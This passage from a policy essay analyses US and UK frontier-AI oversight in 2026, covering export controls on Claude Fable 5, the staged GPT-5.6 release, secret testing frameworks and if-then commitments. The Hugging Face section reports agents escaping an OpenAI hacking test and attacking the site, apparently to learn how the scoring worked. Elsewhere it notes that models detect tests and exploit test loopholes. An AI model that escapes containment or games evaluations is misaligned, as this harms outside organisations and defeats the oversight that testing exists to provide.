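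The 30 days run until the release to trusted partners, and the order also sets no limit on how long a model can stay with them before its public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines a trusted partner, so the government and a developer could keep a model within a small group indefinitely. Because the tests are classified, a company also can't work out for itself whether a model will qualify.

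In principle, though, a company could ignore the procedure. Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute, and argues that courts would quickly have stopped any mandatory permit system based on it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise clients that the order sets no penalty for staying out, although a company that did so might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Jones Walker observes that the framework has most features of oversight but lacks "the ability to say no".

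### The suspension of Fable 5

On the evening of Friday, June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different tool, national security export controls, to bar Anthropic from giving two recently released models to any foreign national, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The models were Claude Fable 5, which was available to the public, and Mythos 5, which was more capable and had narrower access. The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

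The ban took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the ban the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21pm and did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, in which a user asked Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen the technique uncover were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The report of the jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, according to Enterprise AI World's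 *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge how serious it was. Anthropic also said in its statement that in the weeks before the launch it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. If so, the company had already done roughly what the order would later invite companies to do, regardless of what the jailbreak could do.

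Anthropic also argued that nobody can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. It did not deny that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and a technical basis.

The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. According to GovCon Wire, Anthropic announced four commitments to expand its cooperation with the government, including one on access and evaluation before release. Fable returned with stricter safeguards that sent more requests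 to a weaker model.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had a new model ready while Fable was still offline. On June 26, OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities. At the government's request, it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners". Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch.

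*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports around 20 partners and describes them as approved by the government. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with officials, which could mean that it asked for permission or merely informed them.

OpenAI did not think Sol had crossed the company's most serious threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol had found bugs and some components of an attack but had not produced a complete, working attack by itself. The company nevertheless said that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. It objected to the government's part in the process and did not want it to become "the long-term default", because delay kept useful tools from people defending their systems. It had agreed this time because it thought cooperation was the best way to get to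 a wide release within weeks.

On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The White House denied making any such decision and, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, said it did not approve or disapprove the release. Altman was by then more positive and told CNBC that it had been "a very productive process", with things to improve next time.

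### An unpublished framework

Both companies had gone through these negotiations before the voluntary procedure existed, which the order required to be designed by August 1. In early August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported an official's statement that the procedure was finished. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House was still keeping it secret and that several senators had written to the administration to ask about it.

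The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most to UK AISI.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since publishing them could help attackers and let companies train their models to pass. But those reasons don't apply to the deadlines, the rights of a company that disagrees with a decision, or what happens after the 30 days. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a company is free to decline.

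### Critics from three directions

Critics from across American politics have concluded that the administration created de facto licensing, in which companies need government approval in practice although no law requires it.

The progressive Center for American Progress argues that the order, the Fable suspension, the GPT-5.6 delay and the secret framework together create a licensing system, though none of them does so alone. Its main worry is that a president who secretly controls access to new models could abuse that power, for example by giving one party's campaign a better model than the other's before an election, or by holding back a company while its competitor goes ahead. The center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October list of open questions,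 so they represent one critic's view.

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation predicted that it would amount to involuntary licensing. In *What Should Be Done*, written in late June, he said that events had proved him right. He complained that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. This uncertainty is expensive because a company earns back much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up, and each week of delay reduces those sales. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which was facing such a delay at the time.

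Ball also predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a safety standard. He was soon proved wrong. Fable was available again by July 1, and GPT-5.6 was reportedly approved a week later, about a month before officials finished the framework. The releases are still consistent with his complaint about unknown requirements, because officials allowed both without publishing any.

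Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". He concluded from the Fable episode that companies that decline the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. His own account doesn't support this very well, because it includes Anthropic's claim that it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that the model was safe. According to public accounts, a reported jailbreak set off the suspension, and Anthropic had not refused a test.

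A progressive, a former Trump adviser and a libertarian agree on this, but they are all interpreting the same two episodes, so their agreement adds little evidence about how the government treats other companies or later models.

### The administration's account

The administration maintains that participation is voluntary. It can cite the disclaimer, the White House's denial that it approved GPT-5.6, and the fact that Trump, unlike Biden, had not used the Defense Production Act on AI companies. OpenAI also agreed to a request, and Altman praised the process afterwards.

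Officials can also say that the danger was real. The House Republican Policy Committee warns in a summary that such models can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with very little human help. Ball agrees that the government had to do something. Finally, the Fable directive restricted only foreigners' access, which is what export controls are for. Americans lost the model because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users.

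That last defence is weak, because the directive took effect before Anthropic could have built a way to check anyone's nationality, so it was bound to shut the models down for a while. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also made the general claim harder to believe when he lifted the controls and wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The White House could reply that Fable needed approval only because it was already under export controls, and that GPT-5.6 was under none.

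### Could a company refuse?

The two episodes differ in ways that matter for the charge of licensing.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| When the government intervened | After the public release | Before it |
| What it used | A binding export-control directive | A request |
| Who had access meanwhile | No customers | About 20 organisations |
| How long the restriction lasted | 18 days until the controls ended | 12 days until the reported green light |
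| Could the company legally refuse? | No | Yes |
| What came before the wide release | Security commitments and a formal decision by the Commerce Department | Talks with officials, and no decision that the White House acknowledges |

Anthropic had no real choice, because companies that break export controls can face civil and criminal penalties. "De facto" is almost too weak a description here, since the department imposed an actual licence requirement on exports, which in practice amounted to a recall at home. The disclaimer in the June order did not protect the company, because the department was not acting under that order.

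OpenAI was legally free to refuse. Nobody knows what would have happened if it had, but the government had shut down a competitor's best model two weeks earlier. Axios wrote that companies with that case fresh in mind need to keep the government happy. OpenAI's own doubts about the model's safety probably made it easier to agree, so fear probably doesn't fully explain the delay. But it had planned an open launch until the government asked for something else, which suggests that the request changed its decision.

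No company has openly defied the government over a release, so there is no direct evidence of what happens to one that does. Anthropic came closest. It complied the same evening, criticised the directive in public and negotiated. It got its models back in less than three weeks, but only after accepting new commitments. The Center for American Progress connects the suspension with the company's earlier fight with the Department of War, and hostility may have played a part. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI can't settle whether it did, because Fable was already public and had a reported jailbreak, while GPT-5.6 was still unreleased.

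From June 12 until early July, these two companies needed the government's agreement in practice before they could offer their best models widely. That meets the definition of de facto licensing. It is much less certain that a lasting system exists. Such a system would need to apply to other companies and later models in a reasonably predictable way, and outsiders cannot check whether it does because the framework is secret.

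The Fable case is an awkward precedent for companies deciding whether to take part in voluntary testing. Anthropic says it cooperated before the launch, but this did not protect it.

### Which power did the pressure rest on?

The pressure on Anthropic came from export-control law, which is much older than the June order, and very little of it came from new testing capacity. On June 12, the agencies still had seven weeks to design the classified tests, and no model had gone through them. A private company gave the warning about the jailbreak. Londoño found no report of an expert-led government evaluation behind the directive. Ball reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the crisis and could not communicate with other agencies.

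The administration blocked the expansion of Project Glasswing in April, before the order existed. The Commerce Department could have sent the same letter to Anthropic even if Trump had never signed the order. Sacks and the companies he spoke for were right to expect something like licensing, but they were wrong about its source in Fable's case.

If anything, poor preparation made the suspension more likely. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that a White House without an orderly process would overreach, and the directive came less than three weeks later. A source told Axios that officials and companies had no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and that export controls might have been unnecessary if they had. The reporting requirements that Trump scrapped in 2025 had covered jailbreaks. Ball says people in AI policy had spent three years trying to educate the government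 early so that it would not overreact when serious risks appeared. All of these people favoured some preparation, and the anonymous source's claim cannot be checked. Still, the explanation fits the order of events better than the stealth objection does.

The GPT-5.6 episode gives the skeptics more support. Section 3 describes a staged release to trusted partners, and OpenAI said it was accepting the delay while it worked with the administration on the order's framework and "a repeatable process for future model releases". The order therefore gave officials a template for their request, though they might have asked for something similar without it. The Fable suspension gave OpenAI a reason to take the request seriously.

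The skeptics can also point to Anthropic's promise of expanded access before release, which it made to get its models back. A voluntary testing programme needs that kind of access, and the government obtained it while export controls were in force. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), published by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights two days after the signing, had warned of a different danger. It argued that the order disclaims mandatory licensing while building the framework for it. A later administration could make that framework compulsory, but in June the government already had coercive power through export controls.

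More testing capacity would not necessarily have prevented the suspension, either. Better testers find more jailbreaks. If Anthropic is right that every model has some, a well-funded CAISI would keep giving officials reasons to intervene, and without an agreed threshold they might suspend models more often. Better testing makes overreaction less likely only if officials have decided in advance which findings are serious enough to act on. The order asked the agencies to set a threshold for which models to examine, not for which findings to act on.

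So preparedness did not cause the Fable suspension, though it probably influenced the delay of GPT-5.6. A regulation skeptic who wants to prevent another suspension like Fable's would gain more from narrowing the government's export powers than from keeping CAISI's budget small.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. The name comes from an order he signed the same day, which tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order doesn't change any statute or impose duties on companies. But the order did start work on a new legal definition for Congress to consider, and that definition could change which products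 some existing laws cover.

The accord became more specific on December 3, when officials met the signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed that by December 31 it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for monitoring its models, partly to ensure that they do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, the companies committed to have minimum internal standards and would "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance.

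This arrangement is closer to Winter and Bullock's audits than to licensing. The companies hire the auditors themselves, and the announced milestones do not include government approval of releases or penalties for missed deadlines. A company that signed under the present administration might reasonably doubt how free it is to withdraw, but it could have had similar doubts about its dealings with the White House before the accord.

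The commitments could still become more binding. Arnold & Porter warns that such voluntary promises can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. As with the tugboat radios, a court might one day ask whether a careful developer would have had an outside auditor. Smaller developers would then have to meet a standard that six very large companies worked out with the White House. Just Security had raised a similar concern about the June order, which directed agencies to design the testing framework with AI developers and mentioned no other group.

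The accord does not limit the power officials used in June. The Commerce Department can still impose export controls on a model with immediate effect, whether or not its developer has signed the accord, hired an auditor or submitted the model for testing.

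## Does preparing first mean acting too late?

In June 2026, the US government took a leading AI model off the market in a single evening, which alarmed people who think officials regulate too readily. Many people concerned about AI risk fear the opposite mistake. They expect governments to still be hiring testers and collecting reports when the chance to pass effective rules has gone. They object mostly to preparing first and leaving binding rules on conduct until a later date that may never come.

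### Evidence that arrives with the harm

The preparedness agenda relies on better information to show governments when to act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" that makes this difficult. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. As with the Collingridge dilemma, a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

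They also report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release. This is a problem for any plan that depends on testers for early warning, since a reassuring result may mean only that the model behaved well while it was being tested.

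The dilemma doesn't favour either side, and Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. It still defers dealing with some risks until researchers know more about the abilities involved, with the expectation that these risks can be foreseen in time as long as safety research speeds up in parallel. The preparedness agenda needs a similar condition, because waiting is reasonable only if governments learn about a danger faster than it grows.

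### Demands for evidence as a way to stall

Some people who ask for more evidence would rather not have any rules. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, promoting biased science and insisting that nobody knew enough to act. They quote three unnamed sources and ask readers to guess the subject of each quotation. One comes from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047.

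The similarity between the quotations proves less than it seems to, because Casper and colleagues chose debates in which the danger turned out to be real. People have also asked for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be small, and their requests would presumably sound much the same.

Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that a government that simply waits for evidence will get a biased sample of it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. Many AI researchers work for the companies that regulation would affect, or have taken money from them.

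This is an objection to waiting passively, and the remedy is close to the preparedness agenda. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They concede that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because those rules produce the missing information. Their fifteen objectives, none of which would let a government block a release, include a government AI institute, registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

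Casper and colleagues are therefore arguing mainly against people who would postpone disclosure laws as well. They also argue that disclosure would lead to stricter rules, as some fear, only if the information persuaded policymakers to go further, and that a democracy should not protect itself from its own access to information. This argument depends on the assumption that officials act on the evidence, which regulation skeptics doubt.

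### A bigger industry and a crowded agenda

People come to depend on AI while governments learn. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. The more people use a model, the more disruption a government would cause by withdrawing it. Governments can't undo some releases. A committee of British MPs heard that nobody can reliably recall certain models once people have copied them widely, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

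But delay weakens some governments more than others. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed that the United States can still restrain a company based there. Britain has no comparable developer and relies on foreign models. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called this a question of "democratic power" in an October 2026 speech reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He argued that if the British state can't control the technologies the country depends on, the people it represents can't either.

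People concerned about AI risk also worry that politicians will pass the easy measures and move on. Casper and colleagues fear that vague calls for more research could become token gestures that stall real policy. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, made a similar complaint about the plans Narayan announced in his speech. She told ITPro that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

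It is hard to show that easy measures displace stricter ones, because nobody can observe the laws that politicians would otherwise have passed. Legislative time is scarce. Saxena found in September 2026 that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and that none had reached the House floor. But many of those bills were mild, so easy measures had stalled in Congress too.

### How far AI moves while a law is made

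People concerned about AI risk are impatient because AI could advance a great deal before a new law takes effect. Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Suppose a law takes 24 months to pass and come into force. If task length doubles every four months, it will double six times in that period, and AI will be completing tasks 64 times as long as when work on the law began. If it doubles every seven months, it will double about 3.4 times, and the tasks will be about 11 times as long.

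In spring 2026, METR estimated that the best model could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. Over 24 months, 64-fold growth would raise that length to 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks, while 11-fold growth would raise it to about four working days.

The seven-month figure comes from METR's measurements since 2019. The four-month figure reflects faster recent progress, and UK AISI gave roughly that number for METR's 80% measure in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Bengio and colleagues report that the length of coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year, which implies a doubling time of at most about seven and a half months. These measurements mostly cover software tasks with a clear right answer, so other kinds of work may follow a different trend. METR also considers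 its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and both projected lengths are well beyond that. A 64-fold increase in task length also does not mean a 64-fold increase in danger.

Fast progress also weakens the case for writing detailed rules now, since a law drafted for today's models would take effect when models are much more capable. Fast progress favours starting early but leaving the details open, which is the purpose of Winter and Bullock's updatable definitions.

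Whether preparation saves time depends on when the need for a law becomes clear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two years of preparation would cut the time needed for a good law from 24 months to 12.

| What the government does | Months until the law is in force | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the law unprepared, as soon as the need is clear | 24 | 64-fold | 11-fold |
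| Sees the need now, but prepares for two years before starting the law | 36 | 512-fold | 35-fold |
| Has already prepared when the need becomes clear | 12 | 8-fold | 3-fold |

People who think the need is already clear compare the first two rows, where preparing first loses a year. People who think the need may become clear later compare the first row with the third, where preparing saves a year. Much of the disagreement over delay therefore comes from the existing disagreement about risk. A government could avoid the delay in the middle row by preparing and drafting a law at the same time.

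The European Union's AI Act took much longer than 24 months. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and Casper and colleagues record that it passed in March 2024. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the survey by Bengio and colleagues. That was more than five years after the proposal, long enough for something that doubles every seven months to double nine times, or grow 512-fold.

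The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, when the models had become important. This history partly supports both sides. Europe failed to anticipate the technology that now matters most when it wrote the first draft, as Winter and Bullock would expect. But because a bill was already under negotiation, legislators could add the new rules to it, and a government that had waited to begin would probably have got its powers later.

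Milder laws can be quicker. California's SB 53 took effect about fifteen months after the governor vetoed SB 1047.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain is the obvious place to look for preparation that never became law. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared six countries and the European Union against their fifteen objectives. The EU fully met nine and partly met five, while Britain met one, because it had an institute.

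Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After a year in office, it had not even published a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress on a bill under him either.

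On November 30, Burnham warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his response. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the institute will publish proposals for international standards. He also wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The government's recent budget put another £500 million into AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services. He did not announce a bill on frontier models.

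Some of this supports the suspicion that the institute took the place of a law. Ministers under pressure to act could point to a respected body that was already acting, and Burnham's offer to test companies' models still depends on the companies agreeing. But Labour promised its law when the institute was already running, so the institute had not ended demand for one. In the comparison by Casper and colleagues, the EU and South Korea had institutes and had passed AI laws, while Canada had an institute and a failed bill. Seven cases are too few to rule out a small effect, but they give little sign that institutes make legislation less likely.

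Britain also had other reasons not to legislate. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks to address. Ministers wanted to attract technology companies by cutting red tape, and an argument over AI and copyright had dominated the last stages of an earlier data bill. Britain needs American cooperation as well. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had for a time blocked testers outside the United States from examining new frontier models. The British institute was testing them again by October.

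These causes could explain the missing bill without the institute. At most, the institute may have made the lack of a bill easier to defend. But the case counts against the more optimistic idea that a government that understands AI well will soon acquire the powers it needs. After three years, the institute still can't compel a company to hand over a model. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the committee of MPs listed this among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. The MPs want a bill in the next parliamentary session and a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training and prohibit a release.

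The institute can at least get a prime minister's attention. It briefed Burnham in a letter that he asked it to publish on November 30. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his summary of the institute's view that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* attribute his new interest to the letter and to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled. It is unclear how much the letter would have achieved without the attack.

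Britain's first legal powers over frontier AI may come from a cybersecurity bill. On October 19, the government proposed a late amendment that would help it learn how AI causes cyber incidents, leaving the details to secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, and objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine it. In *Cyber security*, Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, thinks the amendment is too narrow because it covers incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" but leaves reporting near misses voluntary. Miller adds that when an MP asked what kind of incident it would cover, the minister had no example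 ready and suggested he might have to answer by letter.

Winter and Bullock expect unprepared governments to legislate like this, hurriedly and without much clarity. Yet Britain was probably the best-prepared country in the world. Its ministers had expert advice available for three years and still left the drafting until after a series of alarming incidents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best known of those incidents began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran an internal test in which it told its models to attempt advanced hacking. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

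The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public warning on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. Companies made both disclosures, although several governments by then had bodies that tested frontier models.

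OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left supposedly closed environments connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. Anthropic might not have found the breaches if OpenAI had kept quiet, which is a good argument for requiring companies to report incidents.

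More government preparation might have changed less than its supporters hope. Pre-release testing happens once a company is ready to show its model to outsiders, but this model escaped during the company's own tests. The security standards on the preparedness lists are mainly meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, whereas OpenAI had failed to contain its agents. A duty to report within 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act, would have made little difference if the 72 hours began when OpenAI discovered its role, because the company disclosed it publicly a day later. Government staff posted inside OpenAI, as the Institute for Progress recommends, might have noticed that the test environment was insecure, but only if they were looking at that test.

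The most relevant measure would have been a rule against running dangerous tests until an independent expert had checked that the models couldn't escape the test environment. That is a binding rule on conduct, so the incident supports the concerned on this point. But the expert would have needed to understand the environment better than OpenAI's own engineers apparently did, so the rule would have depended on the expert staff that preparation is supposed to provide.

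Congress's response also shows the danger of legislating in haste. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would make companies keep a working off switch for their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies to systems a company offers to others, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

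The incident is also encouraging for people willing to wait for evidence, since a serious warning came well before a catastrophe. But the warning came because the agents had attacked a company that noticed and spoke up. There might be no such warning if a model quietly copied itself elsewhere or helped someone with a weapon.

### Lead times, votes and asking for more

Winter and Bullock first answer the charge of delay by arguing that institutions take years to build, so preparing is a form of early action. They add that people are bad at reacting to exponential growth. In early 2020, epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu, and for more than a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power's growth would slow.

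This is a good reason to begin hiring now, but it applies equally to legislation. The AI Act took longer to reach enforcement than Britain took to build one of the world's leading testing bodies. If governments underestimate exponential trends, they will probably start writing laws too late as well. To justify legislating later, Winter and Bullock have to rely on their other argument, that rules written now would be bad. That argument is more persuasive against a detailed licensing system than against a simple requirement to contain dangerous tests.

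In their second reply, from April 2026, they argued that sweeping measures such as an international ban on frontier development or a moratorium on building data centres had "no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future", so even people who want them should support measures that can pass.

Events since then have weakened this reply but not refuted it. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that in September more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked Burnham to support a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. The government declined, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in November American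 voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, and that 56% told an exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many of these voters may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than catastrophe.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the same elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto with every member voting would take 290 and 67, so even if all the Democrats agreed, 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. The odds of strict federal rules are probably still below 37%, the level at which the concerned person in the worked example should refuse to give up campaigning for them.

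The reply is weaker in Britain, where Labour has had a large majority since 2024 and could have passed the moderate bill it promised. In 2025 polling reported by City AM, 90% of the public wanted developers to get approval before training frontier models. Such polls exaggerate how much people care, since agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, but they give no sign that voters prevented the bill. It didn't pass because ministers hadn't decided to act, and politicians who control the votes can use claims about what is politically realistic as an excuse.

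Finally, Winter and Bullock tell people who are worried about AI risk that they can support preparedness and keep asking for more. Many have done so. The *AI 2027* team signed the joint essay in 2025 and a year later called for delaying superintelligence by ten years. The British MPs praised their country's institute and used its lack of power as an argument for a regulator.

Whether this works in Congress depends on what else a mild bill contains. The FRONTIER Act would give people worried about AI risk the disclosure, incident reports and audits that most of them want. But the version its sponsors introduced would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas, according to Broadband Breakfast. A campaigner who supported that version would give up the chance of stronger rules in California or New York. On November 19, Lori Trahan, one of the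 sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws that are more protective, but a week later she had not released the text.

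## Can a promise to act later be made credible?

Both objections concern what happens after governments have prepared. Skeptics expect rules to follow whether or not they are needed, while those concerned about AI risk expect the rules never to come. A legislature could try to answer both by passing a rule now that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. Skeptics would face no new restriction unless that happened, and the concerned would not have to win another vote just when AI companies had the most money at stake.

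This kind of rule or promise is called an if-then commitment. Karnofsky (2024) explains the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He had helped METR develop the idea the year before. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

### One commitment in four parts

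An if-then commitment needs a trigger, a test that detects it, a required response and someone to enforce the response. Karnofsky's main example is a model that can advise people on making weapons. Some chemical and biological weapons are fairly cheap to make, but few people know how to make them and even fewer want to. A model that could replace a human expert would give that knowledge to anyone who could use the model.

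The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability to give a malicious novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%, and that the novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months.

The most direct test would be to give novices the model and a laboratory, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody could run that experiment safely. Researchers could instead set tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, but this is still slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the AI in a chat with novices and use the transcripts to write automated tests. In 2024, evaluators mostly used simpler tests, such as chemistry and biology questions that are easier than the real task.

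A model that fails the easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may still be unable to give useful advice, so such questions become less informative as models improve. Evaluators can also underestimate a model by prompting it badly, or overestimate it because it has memorised the answers. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the response begins when a model seems close to the tripwire. This reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model, but it also restricts some harmless ones.

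Once the tests show that a model has reached the tripwire, the developer may release it only if determined users reliably fail to get weapons advice from it. The developer must also store the model where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both must not release the model or even keep it, so it would probably have to pause development as its models approach the tripwire.

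In 2024, the companies enforced their own commitments through their boards and, in some cases, planned outside audits. Karnofsky hoped that independent auditors would take over and that governments would eventually write the proven parts into law, perhaps as soon as two years later.

### What each side would gain

Karnofsky expects the bargain to appeal to people with opposite forecasts. Someone who thinks the dangerous ability is imminent expects strict safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is very distant expects little more than some testing.

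The earlier worked example can show how much each would gain. As before, a catastrophe costs 200 units, and binding rules cost 20 and avert 90% of the loss. Suppose the tests cost 1 unit, detect a real danger early enough in 80% of cases, and raise a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no danger. Suppose also that the rules work as well after the trigger as they would have from the start.

| Policy (invented numbers) | Net value at a 3% chance | Net value at a 40% chance |
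|---|---|---|
| Preparation alone | +0.5 | +19 |
| Binding rules now | −14.6 | +52 |
| Binding rules after a trigger | +1.9 | +49.6 |

Both people prefer the conditional rule to preparation alone, and the concerned person loses little by waiting. But this assumes that the rule will take effect when the tests detect danger. If the concerned person thought there was only an even chance of that, the rule's value to them would fall from 49.6 to about 24, and if they thought the chance was below about 40%, preparation alone would be worth more to them.

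### Promises that companies could rewrite

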